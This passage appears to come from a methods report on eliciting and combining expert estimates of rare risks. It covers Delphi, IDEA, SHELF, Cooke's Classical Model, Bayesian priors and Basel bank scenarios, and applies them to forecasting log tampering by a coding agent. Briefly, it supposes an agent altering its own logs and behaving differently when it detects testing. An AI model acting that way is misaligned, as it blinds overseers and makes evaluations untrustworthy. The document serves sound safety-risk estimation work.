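Discussion could also make experts' errors more alike. Hanea and colleagues examined this in a four-year forecasting tournament that began in 2011, where 150 participants used IDEA in groups of about ten to answer questions about world events. The dependence between group members' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. These groups discussed the questions online and gave their final estimates anonymously, so the finding may not apply to a workshop where everyone hears the boss's opinion.

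Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for these measurements. Hanea and colleagues cite reviews of Delphi studies in which estimates converged over several rounds without necessarily becoming more accurate. If an organiser stops when the experts agree, the timing may reflect only how long they were willing to keep disagreeing.

### Five experts who differ by a factor of 1,000

Suppose a company asks five experts how many serious log-tampering incidents, as defined earlier, its coding agent will cause in 2027. Privately, a test engineer estimates 0.1, a forecaster 0.3, the head of security 1, an alignment researcher 10 and an incident responder 100. All the figures in this example are invented.

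The incident responder's estimate is high for two reasons. She knows that many customers let the agent write to its own logs, which the others don't realise. She has also counted a faulty update that affects 300 customers as 300 incidents, although under the company's rules it is one. The others need to hear about the log access, and someone needs to correct her count.

In an open workshop, the head of security speaks first and says "about one". The test engineer and the forecaster find this close enough, and the alignment researcher says it might be a little higher. The incident responder withholds a higher estimate to avoid looking alarmist.

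In a Delphi exercise that returns only numbers, the experts see that the median is 1 and move towards it. Their second estimates are 0.2, 0.5, 1, 5 and 30. The highest is now 150 times the lowest, down from 1,000 times, but nobody has learned anything about the agent. If the organiser also returned written reasons, the others could learn about the customers' permissions. The group would discover the counting mistake only if the responder happened to explain how she had counted.

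In an IDEA discussion, the group learns both reasons when someone asks her how she reached 100. Her second estimate is 20, and the others write down 1, 2, 3 and 10. A SHELF group has the same discussion and then agrees on a median of 4 incidents, with a 25% chance of fewer than 2 and a 25% chance of more than 10.

| Procedure | Result | What the record keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open workshop | About 1 | The agreed figure and the minutes | The private estimates and the responder's knowledge |
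| Delphi with numbers only | Median 1, range 0.2 to 30 | Every estimate from both rounds | The reasons, including the counting mistake |
| IDEA | Average 7, range 1 to 20 | Both rounds and the reasons for the changes | The remaining disagreement, if the company reports only the average |
| SHELF | Median 4, middle half 2 to 10 | The first estimates, the reasons and the agreed distribution | Each expert's own view after the discussion |

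A poorly run IDEA discussion could miss both reasons, and a good chair could bring them out in an open workshop. But if the workshop misses them, the company has no private estimates that would show the failure. Even with IDEA, the result depends on how the company combines the answers, since the average of the first five estimates is 22 and their median is 1.

### Choosing a panel for AI agents

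Estimating the risk of log tampering requires several kinds of knowledge that few people combine. Security staff know which records an intruder or an agent could alter and which alarms would go off. Alignment researchers know how models have behaved when a task became difficult or when they appeared to be unobserved. Deployers know which permissions they actually grant and whether the employee assigned to approve risky actions reads the requests. Incident responders know how much damage past failures did and how long they went unnoticed. Trained forecasters may know little about agents, but they are practiced at finding base rates and stating their uncertainty as a probability.

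Hemming and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing a subject, applying that knowledge to a new situation and expressing it in probabilities. Someone can be excellent at the first and poor at the other two. Murray and colleagues want experts who understand both AI and the field where the harm would occur, but found so few that they also tried language models as estimators. A mixed panel can also help with the shortage if its members can explain things to one another.

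A panel is better with at least two people from each speciality. Gosling's chapter notes that when only one expert knows a topic, that person typically dominates the discussion and the others are often happy to defer. If a panel of five has only one alignment researcher, all five members may therefore give that researcher's estimate. The chapter also advises against large differences in seniority, which for an AI company could mean keeping the chief scientist off a panel of junior engineers. The chief scientist can still brief the panel and answer its questions.

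Titles and reputation are poor guides to who will estimate well. In the Great Barrier Reef exercise, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge had an important correlation with accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not those their peers had recommended. Men's 80% ranges contained the true value 61% of the time and women's 81%, although the women's ranges were somewhat wider. These results come from one exercise with 14 questions. They are a reason to invite a varied group, but not to choose members by sex.

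Experts with different job titles can still share assumptions. People who work on AI safety often read the same papers, know one another and move between the same few organisations. If they all overlook a way for an agent to fail, a private first round won't reveal it.

If n experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, their average is as reliable as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.6, five experts are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, and twenty are equivalent to only 1.6. With a correlation of 0.2, five experts are equivalent to 2.8. The company would therefore gain more from adding a few people who learned about failures elsewhere, such as payment fraud investigators or engineers who study outages in ordinary software, than from adding another fifteen colleagues from the same field.

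Recruitment can make the problem worse. Jiang and colleagues warn that people who are eager to take part may have stronger opinions than those who decline. They suggest choosing experts at random from an eligible list where possible, and recording why people refuse. Recruiting at a conference is convenient, but Gosling notes that attendees may all come from one academic field. For AI agents, a list drawn from safety conferences would probably miss most deployers and incident responders.

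Before the experts give estimates in SHELF, the facilitator asks them what expertise is missing from the room. Any of these procedures could include the same question. If the panel on log tampering answers that nobody present has administered a customer's logging system, the company can find someone who has before the first round. If it can't, it should record the gap next to the estimate.

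## Weighting experts by their calibration

In the log-tampering example, the average of the panel's first estimates was 22 incidents a year and the median was 1. Both calculations give the five experts equal weight. It would make sense to give more weight to an expert who had a record of estimating similar quantities well. But experience and reputation are poor guides to accuracy, so the company would have to test its experts.

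In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, published the Classical Model, which weights experts by their calibration. It tests experts with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, and gives those who did better more weight on the questions that matter.

### How the Classical Model scores experts

For every question, each expert gives a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers 100 seed questions, about 5, 45, 45 and 5 of the true values should fall in the four intervals.

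The calibration score measures how well the actual shares, s, match the stated probabilities, p. The analyst first calculates the relative information, which is zero when the two match exactly and grows as they diverge:

I(s, p) = sum over the four intervals of s × ln(s ÷ p)

Bakker (2004), in *Quantifying Operational Risk within Banks according to Basel II*, works through an example with ten seeds. One true value falls below the expert's 5% quantile, three fall between the 5% quantile and the median, five fall between the median and the 95% quantile, and one falls above that. The shares are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so the relative information is:

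0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.05) = 0.0697

The analyst multiplies this by twice the number of seeds, which gives 2 × 10 × 0.0697 = 1.39. For a perfectly calibrated expert answering many independent questions, this statistic follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to one. (Bakker's general formula gives one degree of freedom too few, but the example uses the right number.) Such an expert would get a value above 1.39 about 71% of the time, so the calibration score is 0.71.

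The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. It falls quickly when an expert's ranges are too narrow. If three of the ten true values fall above the expert's 90% ranges and three fall below, and the other four are evenly split above and below the expert's medians, the score is 0.002.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's answers and the true value, if known, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score measures how much more concentrated the expert's probabilities are than an even spread over that range:

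information = ln(width of the whole range) + sum over the four intervals of p × ln(p ÷ width of the interval)

In another of Bakker's examples, two traders forecast the next day's opening level of the AEX, the Amsterdam share index. The first gives quantiles of 325, 340 and 380, and the second gives 310, 320 and 340. With an extended range of 303 to 387, the first trader's information score is 0.28 and the second's is 0.74. The second trader is more informative, but the index opens at 341.83, just above that trader's 95% quantile. When answers span several powers of ten, the analyst takes their logarithms before calculating the scores.

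An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their average information score. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The table shows three invented experts and a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.8 | 0.568 | 56% |
| B | 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.450 | 44% |
| C | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0.005 | 0% |

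The combined distribution is a weighted mixture of the experts' distributions. If A gives a 20% chance of more than ten incidents and B gives a 5% chance, the combined probability is 0.56 × 20% + 0.44 × 5%, or about 13%. C gives the narrowest ranges but does not affect this figure. Calibration scores can differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of three, so an expert can't make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges.

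In practice, the software chooses the cut-off by scoring the mixture on the seed questions as if it were another expert and finding the cut-off that gives it the highest product. In theory, the cut-off also ensures that experts who answer a long enough series of questions can expect their best score only by stating what they really believe. This protection is weaker with only ten or twenty questions.

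### Bakker's study at "Bank B"

Bakker tried the model at an anonymous bank, "Bank B", for a master's thesis that Cooke supervised. The bank held securities for clients. The study covered two of its operations: conversions, which replace one security with another, and payments of bond coupons and share dividends.

Ten employees took part. After an hour and a half of training, they spent 45 minutes to an hour answering 16 seed questions and 19 questions about the bank's risks. The seed questions came from the bank's records, with eight for each operation. They included how many conversions the bank had completed in 2003 (3,605) and how many hours staff had spent on conversions in the second half of that year (12,100).

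Most of the employees were very poorly calibrated. Only one of the ten had a calibration score above 0.05. The table shows three of the employees and two ways of combining the judgments of all ten.

| | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 2 | 0.000000000004 | 2.14 | almost 0 |
| Expert 3 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 0.133 |
| Expert 5 | 0.003 | 1.67 | 0.006 |
| Equal weights | 0.338 | 0.32 | 0.109 |
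| Performance weights | 0.430 | 0.76 | 0.326 |

Equal weighting produced a mixture better calibrated than any individual expert, because mixing ten conflicting opinions gives a wide range. But the mixture was so vague that the product of its two scores was lower than expert 3's. Performance weighting gave 96% of the weight to expert 3, 4% to expert 5 and none to the other eight, and the result scored better on both measures than the equal-weight mixture. However, Bakker used the same 16 seeds to set the weights and to score them, which favours performance weights.

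A good calibration score also did not mean that the estimates were useful. In a version that adjusted the weights for each question and had the same calibration score of 0.43, 14 of the 16 true values fell inside the 90% ranges. One was the total that clients had claimed over coupon and dividend payments in half a year, about €12,600. It counted as a success even though the combined median was €15 million and the 90% range ran from about €1,000 to €117 million.

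The scores were also sensitive to the choice of questions. When Bakker removed one seed at a time and recalculated the weights, the calibration score fell from 0.43 to about 0.08 for five seeds and rose to 0.54 for eight. Bakker considered the results robust because the combined distributions changed little. That is a fair defence of the distributions, but the changes in the score suggest that the difference between 0.43 and 0.34 means little. The seeds also weren't independent. Two asked for the number of certain complaints about conversions in February 2004 and the average number per day in that month, and another two did the same for coupon and dividend payments. An expert who misjudged the monthly total would probably get both questions wrong.

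Bakker then scored the experts on each operation separately. Expert 6 ranked last of the ten on conversions, with a calibration score of 0.00000004, and first on coupon and dividend payments, with 0.185. The scores suggest that skill may not carry over even between related activities at one bank, though each operation had only eight seeds and expert 3 did well on both.

### How the tail overwhelmed the weights

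The exercise was meant to find the capital the bank needed, which under Basel II meant the 99.9% quantile of its yearly losses. The experts had given no quantile above 95%, so the result depended on Bakker's assumptions about the top 5%.

Excalibur, the standard software for the Classical Model, spreads the 5% of probability above the 95% quantile over the range from there up to the top of the extended range. This gave a capital requirement of €390 million for two operations at a bank with a gross income of about €100 million. With the same experts, weights and answers, fitting a Pareto curve to the upper part of each distribution gave €38.8 million, and a simple extrapolation from the quantiles just below 95% gave €11.1 million.

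The €390 million figure was so high partly because the top of the extended range depends on every expert's answers, including those of experts with no weight. For one question, expert 9 alone set both ends of the range, despite having failed the calibration test. Bakker called the result absurd and suggested that the Basel Committee require the 95% or even the 90% quantile instead. The evidence could have supported an estimate of a lower quantile, but banks would then have had no capital for the rare losses that the rule was meant to cover.

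Bakker also warned that experts could manipulate the result if they could tell which questions were seeds. The seeds would have been easy to spot at Bank B because they came first in each half of the questionnaire and asked about specific past periods, while most of the other questions asked about "an arbitrary month" or year. A manager who wanted a lower capital requirement could have answered the seeds honestly to earn a high weight and then understated the rest.

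### Later use in finance

There is little public evidence that banks or insurers took up the method. *SEJ applications* (2022), a list on Cooke's website of work on structured expert judgement, has 47 entries for ecosystems and public health, 31 for natural hazards, four for banking and finance, and one for information security. The four finance entries are three theses, including Bakker's, and a magazine article. A 2017 article in *The Actuary* proposed adding seed questions to the scenario questionnaires that experts answer individually, and weighting the answers by performance, but it named no institution that did so. Banks may have used the method privately, and such work would not appear on a public list.

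One obstacle may have been a shortage of relevant seed questions. A bank has plenty of data on complaints and late payments but very little on rogue traders, and a manager might reasonably object to losing influence over a rogue-trading estimate because of a bad guess about complaints. Telling a senior manager that their estimates would get zero weight would also be awkward.

### Equal weights or performance weights

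Much more evidence comes from outside finance. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, report the calibration scores of 322 experts from studies before 2006. About 73% of them scored below 0.05, so Bank B's employees were worse than usual, but not exceptionally so. Combined distributions did far better, with fewer than 7% scoring below 0.05 across 74 studies, whether the weights were equal or based on performance.

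Hanea and Nane compared the two kinds of weights in the 63 studies with at least ten seeds. Performance weights gave clearly better calibration in 32 studies, equal weights did in five, and the difference was too small to matter in the other 26. Performance weights also gave more informative distributions in the great majority of studies. But as at Bank B, the analysts had used the same seeds to choose the weights and to judge them.

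Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, made this criticism in 2008. He left out one seed at a time, set the weights using the others, tested the mixture on the omitted seed, and found no clear advantage for performance weights. Cooke replied that this test was biased against them. Leaving out a seed that an expert answered very badly raises that expert's weight, so the mixture relies on that expert most for the question they got wrong. Cooke's objection is sound, and it is strongest when there are few seeds, because a single answer can then change an expert's score greatly.

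A fairer test is to hold out a larger group of seeds, set the weights using the rest, and score the mixture on the held-out group. Colson and Cooke (2017) used this method in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*. According to Hanea and Nane, the results confirmed the earlier pattern that performance-weighted mixtures were at least as well calibrated as equally weighted ones, and more informative.

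Two individual studies show a trade-off instead. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) gives their results from using about half the seed questions to set the experts' weights and the rest to test those weights.

| Study | Weights | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pbearl | Performance | 0.149 | 0.617 | 0.072 |
| Pbearl | Equal | 0.271 | 0.167 | 0.046 |
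| Vesuvius | Performance | 0.277 | 1.176 | 0.231 |
| Vesuvius | Equal | 0.520 | 0.756 | 0.380 |

In both studies, equal weights were better calibrated but less informative. Two studies can't settle which method is better in general, but where this trade-off appears, the choice depends on how much the user values a narrow range. A company choosing between two safeguards may value it highly. An insurer that could go bankrupt if losses exceed its range should care more about calibration, so equal weights would have suited it better in these two studies.

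Other researchers have run similar tests, but Cooke disputes some of them. Lin and Cheng's scores for 28 studies differ widely from the published ones, and Cooke could not tell which data they had used for six of those studies. He also reports that a review found an error in how Flandoli and colleagues' program chose the weights. These may be mistakes, but it is uncomfortable that so much of both the favourable evidence and the checking comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators.

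Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two critics of the method, argued in 2015 that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful. According to Hanea and Nane, Cooke holds that anyone who accepts his principles for combining opinions, such as testing experts against data and treating them fairly, has to say what further condition the method violates. This is an odd place to put the burden of proof, because a company can accept all of these principles and still want to know whether the weights improve its decisions. Hanea and Nane acknowledge that nobody has been able to test this.

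Neither side's evidence supports fine distinctions between experts. With ten seed questions, the highest possible calibration score is 0.83, because a perfect score would require 5% of the true values, or half a question, to fall below the expert's 5th percentile. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who answer ten seed questions identically except for four medians. One scores 0.83 and the other 0.39. The second expert's four medians are exactly right, but they lower the score because the model counts a true value that equals the median as falling below it. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good. They also recommend at least 15 seed questions for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, instead of the eight to ten that Cooke originally suggested.

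### Combining very small probabilities

The analyst also needs a rule for combining the experts' answers, and for rare events this rule can matter more than the weights. Suppose four experts put the annual probability of a serious failure at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 360, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is about 1 in 3,200.

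The arithmetic mean is right if one of the experts is correct and the analyst has no idea which. There is then a one-in-four chance that the true probability is 1 in 100, which alone contributes 1 in 400 to the mean, and the other three estimates add little. If the most pessimistic expert drops out, the mean falls from about 1 in 360 to about 1 in 2,700, but it barely changes if the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion.

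Using the geometric mean amounts to assuming that every expert is estimating the same true value and is wrong by a random factor, with "ten times too high" as likely as "ten times too low". Averaging the logarithms lets these errors cancel out. The assumption is reasonable if the experts have the same evidence and differ mainly in how they turn an impression into a number, but not if the pessimist knows about a flaw that the others have missed. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme optimism. The change from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion would lower it to about 1 in 32,000, and a single answer of zero would make it zero.

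Even if the errors behave this way, the geometric mean is too low for calculating expected losses. When four experts disagree this much, the true probability is very uncertain, and the possible values above the geometric mean raise the expected loss more than the values below it lower it. If the errors are independent and follow a lognormal distribution, the expected probability is about three times the geometric mean, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

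Geometric averaging can also change a total that the experts agree on when the analyst has divided a scenario into routes. Suppose an agent can fail by two routes that can't both happen. One expert gives the first route a probability of 1 in 100 and the second 1 in 10,000, and another expert gives the reverse. They agree that the total is about 1 in 100. The arithmetic mean preserves that total. The geometric mean gives 1 in 1,000 for each route and 1 in 500 for the total, which is about a fifth of what both experts believe.

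A median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. This limits the influence of a careless or dishonest expert, but also of an expert who is right when the others are wrong. In the log-tampering example, the incident responder's knowledge of customers' permissions would not have affected the median if nobody had discussed it.

With full distributions, an analyst can also average the experts' quantiles, taking the mean of their 5% quantiles, then of their medians, and so on. This can produce a range that none of the experts believes. If one expert's 90% range is 1 to 3 incidents and another's is 97 to 99, the averaged range is 49 to 51. A mixture would give about half the probability to each expert's range. Cooke tested quantile averaging, which he calls harmonic weighting, on 33 studies. Its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 of them and below 0.001 in nine. It had the best product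 of calibration and information in only four studies.

The Classical Model takes a weighted arithmetic average of the experts' probabilities, so a pessimist with even a small weight can dominate the result. Suppose the expert who said 1 in 100,000 does best on the seed questions and gets 96% of the weight, while the other three share the remaining 4% equally. The combined probability is about 1 in 6,300, which is 16 times what the favoured expert believes. If the cut-off removes the other three, the combined probability falls to 1 in 100,000. Whether an expert gets a weight of about 1% or zero can therefore matter more than all the other differences between the weights, and it may depend on one or two seed questions.

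The arithmetic mean with equal weights is the better default for an insurer or developer that needs an expected number of incidents, provided the analyst has checked the highest estimate for mistakes such as the incident responder's double counting. The analyst should also report the individual estimates, since one expert's estimate accounts for nearly all of the "1 in 360" figure.

### Why twenty seeds cannot test one-in-1,000 estimates

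The Classical Model uses seed questions to test experts' 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. A 1-in-1,000 loss is at the 99.9% quantile, and asking for that quantile on every seed question would not help much. Over 20 seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert has a 98% chance that no true value exceeds their stated 99.9% quantile. An expert who understates the risk tenfold, so that true values exceed the stated quantile 1% of the time, still has an 82% chance of the same result.

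With 1,000 seed questions, the first expert would expect one such surprise and the second would expect ten, which is usually enough to tell them apart, but no panel is going to answer that many. Yes-or-no seed questions have the same problem. If an expert gives each of 20 events a probability of 1 in 1,000 and none of them happens, the true probabilities could easily have been 1 in 100.

Ten seed questions test even the 95% quantile only weakly. Suppose true values exceed an expert's 95% quantiles 15% of the time, three times as often as they should. That expert still has a 54% chance of at most one such miss in ten questions, and a well-calibrated expert would usually have zero or one as well.

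A good score on ordinary seed questions is therefore only indirect evidence of how well an expert can estimate the probability of rare events. It shows that the expert knows something about the subject and can admit uncertainty, and both should help with rare events too. But telling a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000 is a separate skill, which the seed questions barely test.

### Seed questions for AI agents

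Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions about the same subject as the target questions, whose answers will become known shortly after the experts respond. Their second choice is questions on the same subject whose answers exist but are unpublished, or questions on a neighbouring subject whose answers will become known later. Their last resort is questions on a neighbouring subject whose answers exist but are unpublished. For a panel on log tampering by a coding agent, a company could draw seed questions from four sources.

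| Source | Example of a seed question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished evaluations | In how many of last month's 4,000 test tasks did the agent edit a file that it had been told to leave alone? | The developer's staff may know the answer |
| Incident counts | How many reports of unwanted file deletion did customers send last quarter? | Many incidents go unnoticed or unreported |
| Red-team outcomes | How many of 50 hired attackers will get the agent to reveal a planted password within two hours? | Hired attackers may differ from real ones |
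| Short-term forecasts | What percentage of customers will let the agent write to its own logs at the end of next month? | The answers arrive after the workshop |

A red team is a group that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. Nobody can know its results or the outcomes of the short-term forecasts in advance, provided that the red team starts after the experts have answered. The company can use equal weights until the answers arrive and then see how much performance weights would change the result. Unpublished evaluations are cheaper but suit outside experts better, because a developer's employee who has seen the results would get an undeservedly high score.

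The answers to seed questions should also be large enough to allow a sensible range. Hanea and Nane describe an expert whose median estimate is that one of ten coral reefs will become diseased. The only lower whole number is zero, but a 5% quantile of zero would imply a one-in-20 chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. Seeds about serious agent failures would have the same problem, because most of their answers would be zero or one. A panel on rare failures therefore has to use seeds about common failures.

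Skill on such seeds should carry over best to the parts of the log-tampering estimate that resemble them. An expert who predicts customers' permissions well is probably a good person to ask how many deployments could suffer log tampering. An expert who predicts red-team results well has shown some understanding of how attackers get past an agent's safeguards, but less of how many criminals will try.

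Experts' calibration on seed questions would carry over least to misalignment. An agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, so an expert could predict every evaluation correctly and still be wrong about what the agent does at work. Severity needs its own seed questions, such as the cost of clearing up past software failures, because knowing how often an agent fails is different from knowing how severe its failures are. Judgements about whether failures tend to happen together also need their own seed questions. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another.

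The seed questions would often be less independent than they look. If all 15 concern one version of one agent, an expert who thinks that version is safer than it is will be wrong in the same direction on most of them. The calibration formula would treat these as separate mistakes and could give the expert a weight of zero for a single misjudgment. Asking about several agents, and about customers and attackers as well as the models, would reduce the problem. When a developer replaces the underlying model, the old scores still help identify experts who tend to give ranges that are too narrow, but they are less useful for identifying who understands the new agent.

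For these reasons, a company should be cautious about letting seed scores set the weights for a rare agent failure. A more modest use of the scores is to go back to any expert who does very badly, find out whether the cause was a misunderstood question, overconfidence or ignorance of the agent, and ask for the estimate again. The company can then publish both the equal-weighted and the performance-weighted results. If the two differ by a factor of 50, anyone relying on the figure should know that it depends on how a few people answered 15 questions that were not about the failure.

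## Combining estimates with data and checking them

A bank that asks a panel of experts to estimate a risk usually also has some data on it, such as a few years of its own losses and reports of losses at other firms. Similarly, a company that runs an AI agent has test results and incident reports. For a rare event, these data are too sparse to replace the experts' estimate, but they can correct it.

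### Mixing, comparing and adjusting

The simplest method is to put scenarios and recorded losses into one data set and fit a curve to it. In 2011, the Federal Reserve, FDIC, OCC and OTS distrusted this approach because it mixes synthetic, subjective scenarios with observed losses. They wanted statistical evidence that it was valid.

In an invented example, a bank with five years of loss records adds a scenario in which it loses €200 million once in 100 years. If the bank enters the scenario as one more row in the data set, it counts as a loss that happened once in five years, 20 times too often. The bank can give the row a weight of one-twentieth, but then the fitted curve appears to come from data when it depends on a frequency that somebody guessed in a workshop.

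Some banks fitted a separate curve to each source and averaged the curves. Shevchenko and Peters describe this as ad hoc because an expert picks the weights. They also describe a more principled rule, which weights each source in inverse proportion to the variance of its error. A source with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. But the rule assumes that the sources are unbiased, which is rarely true of scenario workshops.

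The separate scenario model that the agencies suggested is called a benchmark. The bank still estimates its risk from losses alone, then calculates a confidence interval around that estimate and checks whether the benchmark's result falls inside. Suppose the main model gives €400 million, with an interval from €250 million to €700 million. If the scenarios give €600 million, the two results are statistically compatible and the bank uses €600 million. If they give €1.2 billion, the bank has to investigate both models.

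A bank with few large losses has a wide interval, so under this rule almost any scenario result will fall inside it and become the estimate. The check is therefore weakest where the bank relies most on its experts.

If both models seem sound but still disagree, the bank may adjust the main result, subject to independent review. The agencies accepted downward adjustments only in extremely limited circumstances. They let a bank rely mainly on scenarios only in rare cases, after it had shown that it lacked enough data, and they expected it to keep collecting more. The developer of a new AI agent will also nearly always lack enough data on serious failures.

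### Updating an estimate with Bayes' theorem

A Bayesian method starts with the experts' estimate, called the prior, and revises it using the data. Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2006) proposed this for banks in *The Structural Modelling of Operational Risk via Bayesian inference*. They had rarely seen banks use it.

The prior is a probability distribution over possible frequencies. A convenient choice is the gamma distribution, which has two parameters, shape and rate, and a mean equal to the shape divided by the rate. If events follow a Poisson distribution, the analyst updates the prior by adding the number of events to the shape and the number of years to the rate.

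The table starts from a prior with a shape of 0.5 and a rate of 5 years, and shows three possible results after ten years.

| Data | Shape | Rate (years) | Mean events a year | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.5 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.0004 to 0.38 |
| No events in ten years | 0.5 | 15 | 0.033 | 0.0001 to 0.13 |
| One event in ten years | 1.5 | 15 | 0.1 | 0.012 to 0.26 |
| Two events in ten years | 2.5 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.038 to 0.37 |

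One event in ten years leaves the mean at 0.1 because it matches the prior mean. Reporting only the mean would hide a large change in the range, whose low end rises from about once in 2,500 years to about once in 85 years.

The new mean is a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed frequency. The weight on the data is the number of years observed divided by the sum of that number and the prior's rate, which here is 10 ÷ (10 + 5), or two-thirds. The rate therefore sets the strength of the prior, and a rate of 5 gives the experts' opinion as much weight as five years of records. A prior with a shape of 5 and a rate of 50 has the same mean of 0.1, but ten years without an event would lower that mean only to 0.083.

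A prior also keeps a bank from overreacting to bad luck. Shevchenko and Wüthrich imagine an event that occurs once in 100 years on average but occurs within two years of the bank starting to keep records. From the records alone, the bank would estimate a frequency of once in two years. With a prior mean of once in 100 years and a rate parameter of 50, it would raise its estimate to about once in 35 years.

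### Eliciting the prior

Few experts could name the shape and rate of a gamma distribution. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest asking for a best estimate of the frequency and a range that the expert thinks has a two-thirds chance of containing the true value. In their example, the expert expects 0.5 events a year and gives a range of 0.25 to 0.75. The gamma distribution that fits these answers has a shape of about 3.4 and a rate of about 6.8 years. One year without an event lowers the estimate to 0.44 events a year, and a second lowers it to 0.39.

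The analyst can check the answer by asking the expert how many years without an event would make them halve their estimate. With a gamma prior, that number equals the prior's rate parameter. If an expert says five years but gives a range that implies a rate parameter of 50, the two answers conflict, and the analyst should ask the expert to reconsider both.

Shevchenko and Wüthrich tested the method on 15 simulated years with a true frequency of 0.6 events a year, starting from the same expert's prior. By chance, the first four years had no events, so the average of the data was zero, while the updated estimate was about 0.3. After 15 years and ten events, the average was 0.67 and the updated estimate was 0.61.

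This example makes the method look better than it is because the prior started close to the truth. An expert who had started at 0.05, with the same relative uncertainty, would have reached only 0.16 after the same 15 years. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so priors built from them are usually too strong. Halving both the shape and the rate keeps the prior's mean but halves its weight, and the resulting change in the estimate is worth reporting.

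Severity estimates are harder to correct with data. In another of the paper's examples, the expert gives a two-thirds chance that the average loss is between 8 and 12, and individual losses vary widely (a sigma of 2). The bank would need about 90 recorded losses before the data counted as much as the expert's estimate. It will never have that many for a rare event, so the severity estimate will remain mostly opinion.

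The method also gives the wrong estimate if it counts the same data twice. In *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007) use a version that takes its prior from industry losses, then adds the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions. They assume that the experts form their opinions independently of the bank's losses, but most banks show experts those losses before asking for their opinions. Suppose an expert has already lowered an estimate from 0.1 to 0.033 because of ten years without a loss. If the analyst then updates on the same ten years, the estimate falls to 0.02 without any new information.

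The analyst can avoid this by updating each expert's private estimate from before they saw the data, or by updating only on data from later years. Neither solves a second problem. This version can estimate the experts' precision from how closely they agree, so five experts with the same blind spot would look very precise.

### How bank scenarios compared with losses

In the Basel Committee's 2008 exercise, many banks had about 20 times as many scenarios above €10 million as recorded losses above that amount. Such a ratio can arise without extreme pessimism, because 20 scenarios that each happen once in 100 years add up to an average of only one loss every five years.

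The gap was much smaller once the Committee took frequency into account. At the median bank, scenarios made up 94% of the combined number of scenarios and recorded losses above €10 million, but 71% of their combined annual frequency. The scenarios therefore implied about 2.4 times as many large losses per year as the records did. In Australia and North America, scenarios made up roughly half of the combined frequency, so the two sources implied nearly the same number of large losses per year.

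The Committee called the loss frequencies from scenarios and from records broadly consistent only for banks that used the AMA. At those banks, the median frequency of losses above €1 million, per €1 trillion of gross income, was 640 a year from scenarios and 816 from records. At other banks, the medians were 993 from scenarios and 288 from records. The Committee thought AMA banks might have better systems for both kinds of data, and warned that the differences might not be significant because banks varied widely.

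The agreement at AMA banks is only mildly reassuring about losses of a few million euros, because experts who have seen their bank's losses can reproduce them without being able to predict future ones. There was little data to check the estimates of larger losses against, since the median bank had no recorded loss above €10 million. The exercise could not test the 1-in-1,000-year estimates.

### The misconduct losses

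Most of the banks' data in that exercise ended in December 2007 or March 2008. The financial crisis then exposed years of bad practice, much of it in mortgage lending. McConnell's *How extreme losses will affect op risk capital models* cites a London School of Economics report that counted about $160 billion in fines and settlements for misconduct between 2008 and 2012. In 2014, BNP Paribas had to pay US authorities $8.9 billion for breaking sanctions.

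Curti and Migueis analysed 300,549 losses at 38 large US banks from 2000 to 2017 in *The information value of past losses in operational risk*. The losses totalled more than $230 billion, 78% of it under "clients, products and business practices", the Basel category that includes mis-selling. The mean quarterly loss per bank was $183 million, but the median was $12 million. A bank could therefore go through many ordinary quarters without learning how large its losses could be in a bad one.

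In the 2008 exercise, the typical bank devoted only 20% of its scenarios to this category and 29% to errors in processing transactions. This suggests that banks focused on the wrong kinds of loss, but the evidence is weak because a few scenarios can describe enormous losses and the two samples contain different banks.

After the crisis, losses from misconduct and other causes often exceeded the capital that the rules required for operational risk. Some banks had calculated that capital with their own models and others with simple formulas, so the shortfall does not show how far the experts were wrong. A direct test would count how many banks later had losses above their pre-crisis 1-in-1,000-year estimates. If the estimates were right, losses at 38 banks would be expected to exceed them about 0.7 times in total over 18 years.

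Even several exceedances would need careful interpretation, because they may not be independent failures of prediction. The mortgage losses were not, since they had common causes and hit many banks at once. But a bank would have made a serious mistake if it had assumed that its mis-selling losses were unrelated to a fall in house prices. An AI company could make the same mistake by treating failures at a thousand customers as independent when they all use the same model.

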